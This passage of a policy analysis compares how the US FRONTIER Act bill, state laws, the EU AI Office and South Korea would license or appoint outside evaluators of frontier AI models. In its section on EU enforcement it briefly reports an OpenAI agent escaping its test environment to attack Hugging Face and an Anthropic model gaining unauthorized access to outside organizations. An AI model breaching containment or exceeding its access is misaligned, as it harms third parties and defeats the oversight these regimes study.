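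The bill sets no deadline for deciding on an application. General US administrative law requires an agency to act on license applications within a reasonable time. A court could enforce that requirement, but a reasonable time for a new and highly technical program could be long. The same law usually requires an agency to give a license holder notice and a chance to correct problems before revoking the license.

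A firm would need the license only to act as an independent verification organization. METR, Apollo and smaller firms could still test models without a license if the developer agreed.

### What the largest developers would owe

The bill would require "very large frontier developers" to hire an IVO. These are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. Most companies that signed the September accord would probably qualify.

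The IVO would judge whether the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and fixes keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Its work would cover models the company uses only internally, and Apollo considers that coverage essential. On request, the company would have to give the IVO prompt access to the staff, systems and unredacted records that the assessment reasonably requires. The company could impose security and confidentiality rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

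The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information made an earlier conclusion unreliable, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report.

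If METR had been working as an independent verification organization, the government would have received the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its report. The Under Secretary could examine any redaction that federal or state officials thought too broad. The public would still see only the redacted version and could not get the original through freedom-of-information requests.

The Under Secretary could also order an ad hoc assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check whether another assessor could reproduce a finding. A developer that failed to hire an IVO, denied it access or missed a reporting duty could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could sue to collect the penalty or get an injunction.

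The bill would fully compel access, but for a private independent verification organization (IVO) instead of the government's own testers. Developers would not need a favorable report before releasing a model, and the bill itself would require them only to explain how they will respond to recommendations. The licensing rules could go further, because they would have to specify when corrective action is mandatory.

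The bill has a lighter requirement for "large frontier developers," which have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period. They must hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, as must very large developers. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good. King compares the audit to checking that a student answered the essay question, and the IVO's work to grading the argument.

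Compliance auditors would not need a license. The bill requires them to have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer would apply these criteria itself when choosing an auditor, and the government could object only afterward. The bill would license those who judge whether a framework is adequate, but the annual audit would be much the same as under the September accord, except that the developer would be legally required to hire an auditor and the auditor would have a right of access.

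### From enactment to a first report

Larkmoor, the imaginary nine-person firm that tests biological risks, could not become an IVO on its own, because an IVO has to assess a company's whole approach to catastrophic risk. But the bill lets IVOs subcontract specialized work. Suppose the bill becomes law on July 1, 2027, and Tarnbrook, an imaginary firm of 60 people, applies for a license and names Larkmoor as its biological subcontractor.

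| Date | Step | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | The bill becomes law | Assumption |
| December 28, 2027 | The Under Secretary issues the licensing rules | 180-day deadline |
| January 31, 2028 | Tarnbrook applies | Assumption |
| July 1, 2028 | Large developers must have hired a compliance auditor | One year after enactment |
| August 1, 2028 | Tarnbrook receives the first license | Assumption, because the bill sets no deadline |
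| August 1, 2029 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO | One year after the first license |
| February 1, 2030 | Tarnbrook delivers its first report | Six-month maximum between reports |
| March 3, 2030 | The developer publishes a redacted copy | 30-day deadline |

On this schedule, the first mandatory report arrives two years and seven months after enactment. It could come sooner if a developer hired Tarnbrook as soon as it got its license. It could come much later, or never, because the duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses an IVO with room to take on a client. An official who disliked the program could therefore stall it by leaving applications undecided, although applicants could sue over the delay.

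The first government study of the IVO market would be due on July 1, 2028, a month before the market had its first member.

Larkmoor would do better as a subcontractor to an IVO than under any of the existing arrangements. Under the bill, a subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO and takes on its obligations for the work it performs. That wording probably gives Larkmoor the IVO's right of access too, so the developer that never answered its emails would have to give it access. The bill is less clear about whether Larkmoor would also share the IVO's immunity from lawsuits, which would matter a great deal to a firm of nine people.

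### The 72-hour referral

If an IVO determines that a model's failings pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The secretary then considers an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

Suppose Larkmoor finds that a model in use inside the company gives novices working instructions for a dangerous virus. If Tarnbrook concludes on a Monday morning that the risk is imminent, it must tell the secretary by Thursday morning. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. Normally the secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.

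A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

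The referral gives private assessors a direct route to the one official who could stop a model, but the secretary does not have to act. The 72-hour deadline runs from the IVO's determination, so an IVO can delay the referral by testing longer before it decides. The bill sets no fine for an IVO that fails to refer, so losing its license is the main sanction.

The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the government might have had to use this power instead of export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. Officials could try to avoid this requirement by giving another reason, such as foreign access to a hacking tool. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part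 of their motive.

### A licensing standard without an agreed measure

The Under Secretary must find that an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk, but there is no agreed way to measure that risk. Larkmoor's biological tests would face this difficulty under the bill, as they would under ISO/IEC 17025.

The definition of acceptable risk makes the problem harder because it calls for comparing benefits with harms. Suppose an assessor values a model's benefits at $50 billion and the damage from the worst plausible attack at $5 trillion. Expected harm is the probability of the attack multiplied by the damage, so the mitigation is acceptable if the probability is below 1 percent. An IVO that estimates 0.3 percent would approve, and one that estimates 3 percent would not. Both would have followed the law, and no accepted method could settle which estimate was right. The comparison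 also allows more danger from a more useful model, and people will disagree about whether it should.

The word "ensure" is also a problem. An assessor's plan cannot ensure that a developer's models are safe, because the developer decides whether to follow the advice. If the Under Secretary read the standard strictly, no applicant could meet it, and the duty to hire an IVO would never take effect. Under a loose reading, a license might mean only that the applicant had written a plausible plan.

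King sees the lack of fixed technical criteria as the bill's greatest strength, because criteria written into law today would soon be wrong. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed an earlier version of this idea, "regulatory markets," in which a government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, also praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting competing organizations improve their methods. It adds that the government can revoke a license when a verifier's work proves inadequate.

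Methods could improve after the first licenses, but the Under Secretary would still need a way to choose the first license holders. Competition would help only if someone could tell good assessments from bad ones, and the clearest evidence of a bad assessment would be a disaster. The Under Secretary could still reject applicants with conflicts of interest, unqualified staff or poor security. Congress could make the finding achievable by requiring a plan that reflects the best available methods, and leave the question of acceptable risk to the assessments.

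### Choosing the assessor, and suing it

Each very large developer would choose its own IVO, and presumably pay it. In the Indian pollution experiment, that arrangement led to false readings. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of the mortgage securities they created.

King expects competition to discipline IVOs because no developer will want an assessor known to be slow or incompetent, but a developer might well want one known to be lenient. Perhaps half a dozen companies would have to hire an IVO, so losing one client could ruin an assessor. The bill does not require a developer to explain why it has dismissed an IVO, and it does not limit how long the two can work together.

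Other provisions reduce the danger. The Under Secretary would see every report at the same time as the company, which would make it harder for the company and the IVO to soften a finding in private. The Under Secretary could also order ad hoc assessments, which could work much like the rechecks in India if a second IVO carried them out. An IVO would risk its license if it overlooked a serious failing, but not if it reported the failing and recommended an adequate fix. That rule pushes assessors toward caution, perhaps so far that they would pad their reports with minor deficiencies. The licensing rules on conflicts of interest could also require companies to change IVOs every few years.

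A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through willful misconduct, so owners of destroyed property could not sue it for their losses. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules and guidance could not be found to have committed it. The definition of willful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs during public health emergencies.

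The case for immunity is that few firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, and a nonprofit such as METR might never apply without protection. Victims could still sue the developer, which has more money and more control over the model. But the immunity covers careless assessments as well as honest mistakes. Investors can sue accountants who approve false accounts, which gives accountants a reason to be thorough even when the client is not. A cap on damages would protect small IVOs while keeping some of that pressure.

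The immunity also makes the license more valuable, which raises the stakes in who decides on applications.

### An officer chosen by the secretary alone

The US Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate principal officers and the Senate to confirm them. Congress can let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers without Senate confirmation. The commerce secretary heads a department, so the bill's method of appointment is lawful only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

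The Supreme Court held in *Edmond v. United States* (1997) that inferior officers are those whose work is directed and supervised at some level by Senate-confirmed officials. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), it found a violation of the Appointments Clause because patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary could make final decisions that no confirmed official could review. The bill would have the Under Secretary issue binding rules and decide who may hold a license, but it does not expressly let the secretary overturn those decisions. A rejected applicant, or a developer objecting to the rules, could use that omission to challenge the whole program.

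An Appointments Clause challenge to the Under Secretary's role would probably fail. The bill gives the Under Secretary no protection from dismissal, so the commerce secretary could presumably remove the official at will. The bill also lets the secretary review the official's decisions, or at least does not bar such review as patent law did in *Arthrex*. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court treated members of a health task force as inferior officers because the health secretary could remove them at will and review their recommendations. Even in *Arthrex*, the Court kept the patent tribunal and let a Senate-confirmed official review its judges' decisions. The bill also reserves its most drastic power, issuing emergency orders, for the commerce secretary, whom the Senate does confirm.

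The remaining worry is more political than legal. The Senate confirms the department's under secretaries for export control and for standards, but it would have no vote on this Under Secretary. The features that make the post constitutional also let a commerce secretary dismiss an Under Secretary who refused a license to a favored firm. Congress could remove the legal doubt by requiring Senate confirmation, which would also let senators question the nominee. But vacancies would then last longer, and without an Under Secretary there might be nobody able to issue licenses.

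### California, New York and Illinois

Three states already have laws on frontier AI, and they differ on who may check a developer. Dunne (2026), writing for a regulatory studies center at George Washington University, says the laws appear to be a coordinated set with shared definitions.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports, requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services but does not require outside audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while government bodies verify their claims, and concludes that California will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

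In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that begin to build a state system for overseeing outside AI evaluators. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency set requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of independent verification organizations (IVOs). The federal bill uses the same term, but the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the California framework voluntary. The agency must designate the organizations by January 1, 2028, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date forbids unregistered people to offer, sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters. By the definition used here, SB 813's designation is closer to accreditation and AB 1405 is closer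 to licensing, although registration may not involve a test of competence.

New York's RAISE Act combines incident reporting with an oversight office. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that legislators passed the act with an audit requirement but dropped the requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The act therefore has no outside auditors to accredit.

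Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, was the first state law to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier developers. The auditors check every year whether a company follows its own framework, much as the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors would. The law firm Akerman and the NYU center both describe the auditors as independent, and neither mentions a state body that approves them.

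The federal bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. It is unclear whether "new" limits the clause to future laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the sponsors evidently think the clause covers existing laws. King, however, describes it as overriding new state rules. The word "enforce" supports the sponsors' reading, but a developer and a state could each make a reasonable case in court.

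If the sponsors are right, Illinois would lose its audit requirement and the other two states would lose most of their disclosure rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and help enforce the federal law. The clause has no delayed start date, but developers would have a year to publish the federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors, which would leave a gap between the state and federal rules. In the Tarnbrook example, Illinois would have to stop enforcing its audits in July 2027, and the federal audit duty would begin in July 2028. Congress could close the gap by delaying the override until the federal duties began. The June draft's override would have expired after three years, but the July version is permanent.

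California's two newer laws might survive the federal clause, which protects only developers. SB 813 is voluntary for developers, and AB 1405 puts duties on auditors. The state and federal systems could still conflict if California barred a federally licensed IVO from working in the state for not registering. States could also keep setting conditions for their own AI purchases, so California could refuse to buy models that its designated organizations had not assessed.

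More than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed the broader override in the June draft. The July bill's override is narrower, which King attributes to the criticism. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit," and she expects more states to follow California. If they do so before Congress acts, the bill will have to displace more laws.

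### Cantwell's and Amodei's alternatives

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Earlier that year, she argued at a hearing that the federal government must lead the testing of frontier models, with help from the national laboratories and experts on cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*).

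Government-led testing would avoid several of the bill's problems. A developer could not choose its assessor, and federal scientists already have clearance to work with secret weapons data. But the government would need to hire many more people who understand frontier models, and its testers would answer to the same administration that promotes the industry. The two approaches could be combined, with federal laboratories measuring dangerous capabilities and IVOs judging how a company manages them. Cantwell's view matters for the bill's prospects because a Senate version would probably go through her committee.

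In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, which resemble the duties in the FRONTIER Act. He also called for government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period and lets the government stop development only when a catastrophe is imminent. Amodei's plan would let the government step in earlier, so the assessor's findings would carry more weight.

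Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to benefit themselves, often by supporting rules that cost their smaller rivals more. The objection has some merit against any plan from a leading developer, and developers would also gain from a federal law that replaced stricter state rules.

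The usual complaint applies less to the FRONTIER Act because the act's heaviest duties fall only on the richest companies. If anything, its thresholds exempt too many developers. King points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on AI and still avoid the IVO requirement if it had little revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power.

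The bill's greater risk of capture involves the assessors. King hopes that former engineers from the major AI companies will staff the IVOs, and those companies would be the IVOs' main customers. The Under Secretary would look to "best practices" when writing the minimum requirements for assessments, and the same small group would have developed many of those practices.

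## The European AI Office

The European Union has already enacted the kind of access power that British ministers promised in 2024 and then shelved. The EU AI Act is a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. Under it, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to open a general-purpose model for testing, appoint an outside expert to do the testing, and fine the developer for refusing. The Commission's AI Office does this work.

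Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. The Commission set up the Office by decision in January 2024, so it could presumably reorganize the Office without new legislation, much as a British prime minister can move AISI. The Commission would keep its enforcement powers, because they come from the Act.

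### Four articles on general-purpose models

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act as of July 27, 2026, Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 covers evaluations, Article 93 covers corrective measures, and Article 101 covers fines. The Act has imposed duties on developers since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change these four articles.

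Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires developers to keep and for anything else needed to judge compliance. A scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request. The panel has 60 independent experts appointed for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks as examples. The AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training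 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The Commission can then request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request under these articles or for failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

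### How the Commission chooses its experts

Article 92 lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must meet the criteria in *Article 68*, which include expertise in AI, independence from every AI developer and the ability to work diligently and accurately. The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, eight days after the enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

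The Commission usually selects experts through a public call for expressions of interest that sets out the selection criteria. It may keep a standing list of experts who responded and appoint from it without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the service through ordinary EU procurement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the experts as coming from the panel, but Article 92 also allows experts from outside it.

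In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into lots for subjects such as biological risks and loss of control. The tender predates the implementing regulation. Winning a contract to build tests for the AI Office does not make a firm an Article 92 expert, though the experience would be useful to a firm seeking an appointment.

The independence rules may exclude some of the best candidates. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contract the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR works inside Anthropic under an agreement, and Apollo Research has an agreement with OpenAI. The Commission only has to weigh these factors, so it could decide that an unpaid access agreement does little harm to an expert's independence. If it took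 a strict view, it would have to rely on academics and on firms that no developer has given access.

The Commission appoints experts case by case, for evaluations it has decided to carry out. A place on the standing list would only spare an expert from competing a second time. It would not oblige a developer to hire the expert or to admit the expert for any other purpose. The nearest parallel is the panel of reviewers from which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority picks a "skilled person" to examine a bank.

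### A refused request

Suppose in March 2027 the scientific panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert," the Act's term for a formal warning, about a model from Quillon, an imaginary American developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion. The panel suspects that the model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus.

The AI Office may start with a structured dialogue, in which it asks Quillon about its internal tests and safeguards. If the answers do not settle the matter, the Office may evaluate the model after consulting the Board. Because it is investigating a systemic risk, it does not first have to show that a request for information was insufficient.

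The Commission appoints Larkmoor, the imaginary biological testing firm, after checking its ownership, contracts and information security. Larkmoor declares its interests and promises confidentiality. Quillon can object in writing, but its objection can end the appointment only if Quillon proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that Larkmoor does not meet the criteria.

The Commission then issues a decision that specifies the access Quillon must give and the deadline. The access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and everything that Quillon's employees can reach. Quillon may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, arguably including safeguards that make the model refuse to answer. The Commission can also require Quillon to switch off its logs so that the company cannot see which questions the testers asked.

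Larkmoor has no authority of its own in this process. It may run the tests the Commission wants, using access the Commission has obtained, and it reports to the Commission. It cannot widen the inquiry or order Quillon to fix anything. EU rules on professional secrecy also apply to it, so it could not publish its findings as freely as METR does. In return, a developer that had ignored its emails would have to deal with Larkmoor.

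After Quillon misses the deadline, the Commission opens proceedings, sends its preliminary findings and gives Quillon at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can then fine Quillon up to €600 million, 3 percent of its €20 billion turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent would be only €6 million, so the €15 million ceiling would apply. Quillon can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

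Larkmoor still has not seen the model. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments," which in other EU laws are charges for each day a company fails to comply, but only when explaining how to set the amount. The sentence that grants the power mentions only fines, so Quillon could argue that the Commission may not charge it by the day. The Commission could also request that Quillon restrict or withdraw the model. Requiring particular safeguards against the systemic risk would be harder, because Article 93 allows this only when an evaluation has raised concerns, and Quillon has prevented the evaluation.

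In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, on a provisional finding that the developer broke the rules. Quillon would probably challenge such an order. Under the Act, the Commission was to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and none of the four articles mentions interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

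The rules set few deadlines for the Commission itself, and similar cases have been slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025, partly for denying researchers access to public data. Quillon would have replaced its model several times in those two years.

### Inspections under the Digital Omnibus

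The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the amended *Article 75*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Office alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert dates these powers to August 2, 2026.

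The Omnibus also gave the Office inspection powers that Article 92 does not provide. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, its officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Office may appoint independent external experts and auditors to assist it, although the article gives the right of entry to officials.

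These inspections are unlikely to be of much use to outside evaluators for frontier testing. They help enforce the rules on AI systems, such as the bans on certain uses, not the separate rules on models. They also apply only within the EU, while most frontier developers do their research in the United States.

### Notified bodies

Under the AI Act, governments designate private assessors, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices. In each member state, a notifying authority assesses firms that apply, designates the competent ones as "notified bodies" and monitors them. If a firm's application includes a certificate from its national accreditation body, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object instead of two months.

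A notified body checks a product before it goes on sale. AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device usually needs this check. Biometric identification systems may need it too if the developer has not followed official technical standards. For most other high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, companies assess their own systems.

The arrangement does not cover frontier model testing because the Act requires no certificate before a developer releases a general-purpose model. A notified body judges whether a system meets the requirements for its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The Act also reserves enforcement of the rules on models for the Commission, so the national authorities that designate notified bodies cannot enforce them.

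The Omnibus links the two systems in one case. When the AI Office supervises a high-risk system that needs an outside assessment, the Commission must now entrust the tests to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The developer pays them directly. Article 75 leaves AI in regulated products to national authorities, so this probably affects mainly biometric systems. If Quillon sold face recognition built on its own model, a notified body might test the face recognition, but it would not examine whether the model could help someone grow a virus. Orrick reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, so the arrangement will not operate at scale for some time.

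### Evaluators that developers hire

Most outside testing of frontier models in Europe will probably happen under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, without any Article 92 decision. Independent experts drafted the code with the AI Office's support, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed, though Meta refused in 2025.

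The code's safety chapter requires a signatory to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk, on top of the signatory's own tests. The evaluators must know the relevant risk, have experience evaluating models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The signatory must give them enough access and time, and may not store or analyze their test questions and results without their permission.

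A developer may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

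The developer first judges who qualifies, and the AI Office can disagree later when it assesses compliance. A developer could therefore choose a lenient evaluator or conclude that nobody suitable exists. In June 2026 the Office used the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) to invite experts to discuss what the requirements should be, and on July 15 it presented a proposal to 19 organizations at an online workshop.

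The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which accompanied the workshop report in October, describes the aim as a system for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk and the skill to test for it, and a developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. Workshop participants had questions and concerns about the scoring, including how to score financial and management independence. The Office calls the report its current view, which may change.

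A scoring system would come closer to general vetting of evaluators than anything AISI or CAISI now does, though it would not be a license. If the Office published only the criteria, they would be guidance, but scoring named firms would create an official list. Developers would have a strong reason to consult that list, because hiring a low-scoring evaluator could leave them short of what the code requires.

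No article of the Act expressly authorizes the Office to grade evaluators. The authority would have to come from the Office's task of judging whether developers comply, which seems enough for scores that have no direct legal effect. An evaluator might struggle to challenge a bad score in court because it has no such effect. Developers that have not signed the code can also point out that the Act requires them to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, but does not expressly require them to use an outside evaluator.

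The European Commission's *Call for participants* of November 27 announces a January 2027 workshop on a harder case, embedded evaluators with employee-like access. The questions include whether such evaluators should have public qualification tiers, whether a regulator such as the AI Office could do the grading, when a developer may redact a report, and whether evaluators should rotate. The Office has evidently not decided whether to grade evaluators itself.

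### Four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

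Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information." For AI systems, Article 75a defines a simple request as one a company need not answer, though it can be fined for a false answer. Article 91 has no such category and requires the developer to supply the information, so it is unclear whether the title weakened the obligation.

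The Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment and explain what they had changed as a result. The Office acted after it judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Virkkunen mentioned "external evaluation" among the subjects of the Office's requests. The scientific panel has since contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

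The Commission has not announced an Article 92 evaluation, the appointment of an outside expert or a fine. But its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases" at a press briefing on September 11. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as a new step for Brussels.

Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents. Its duties apply to developers that place models on the EU market, and an agent in a test environment may be running a model that is not on the market. However, developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which supports the Commission's position by suggesting that some duties begin before release. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, the Office could not demand to test the internal models that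 worry Apollo Research most.

Critics also doubt that the Office has enough people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission replies that it has established the structures and competencies it needs, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser. Appointed experts could make up for part of the shortage, but officials would still have to choose them, supervise them and defend their findings in court.

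The Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue is a sensible way to improve paperwork, but relying on it first is less convincing after two cases in which models broke into other organizations' systems. The Office apparently accepts this in part, since it has sent formal requests.

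Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers still largely define for themselves what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. An appointed expert could then see where the developer had stopped and test beyond that point.

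Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Martino Lena considers this useful but insufficient. The implementing regulation already allows the same access as a developer's own employees have, but only for a specific evaluation with a stated purpose. A permanent team would probably need the developer's consent or an amendment to the Act.

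## Institutes in South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada

Of the four countries, only South Korea has written its AI safety institute into an AI law. The AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, gives the institute the kind of statutory basis that British ministers promised AISI and a US House committee approved for CAISI. But the act gives the institute no power over developers or evaluators. The science ministry holds the powers to investigate companies and give them orders.

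### South Korea's Article 12

The Ministry of Science and ICT opened the institute in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the act, and placed it inside ETRI, a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. At the opening ceremony, the institute signed a memorandum with 24 companies, universities and research bodies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The group resembles the consortium NIST set up that year. Its members cooperate with the institute, but membership does not certify their testing ability.

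Article 12 then supplied a legal basis. KLRI (2026), the Korea Legislation Research Institute, publishes the contents of the act as amended in January 2026, with the institute still in that article. It authorizes the science minister to operate an institute that protects people's lives, health and property from the risks of AI. Its tasks are:

- defining and analyzing risks
- research on safety policy
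- research on criteria and methods for evaluating safety
- research on safety technology and standards
- international cooperation
- helping developers meet the safety duties in Article 32
- other safety work that the government adds by decree

These are all research or assistance tasks. The government could not use a decree under the last item to make developers hand over models, because under the Korean constitution a decree can only fill in what an act has delegated to it. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes an institute that will oversee safety assessments, which goes further than the list does. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, urged the National Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems already in use, which suggests that it does not clearly have that authority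 now.

The ministry also keeps control of the institute's form. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the minister establishes, designates or operates the institute, so a minister could presumably move it to a different host. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that the act also provides a legal basis for other bodies, including an AI Policy Center and the Korea AI Promotion Association, which promotes the industry and is not a regulator. Being included in a statute makes a body harder to abolish, but its power to issue orders depends on the statute's other provisions.

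### The minister's powers

Article 32 puts safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold reported in Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure. A developer must identify, assess and reduce a model's risks throughout its life, maintain a system for responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the minister. The developer does this work itself and has no duty to bring in an outside evaluator.

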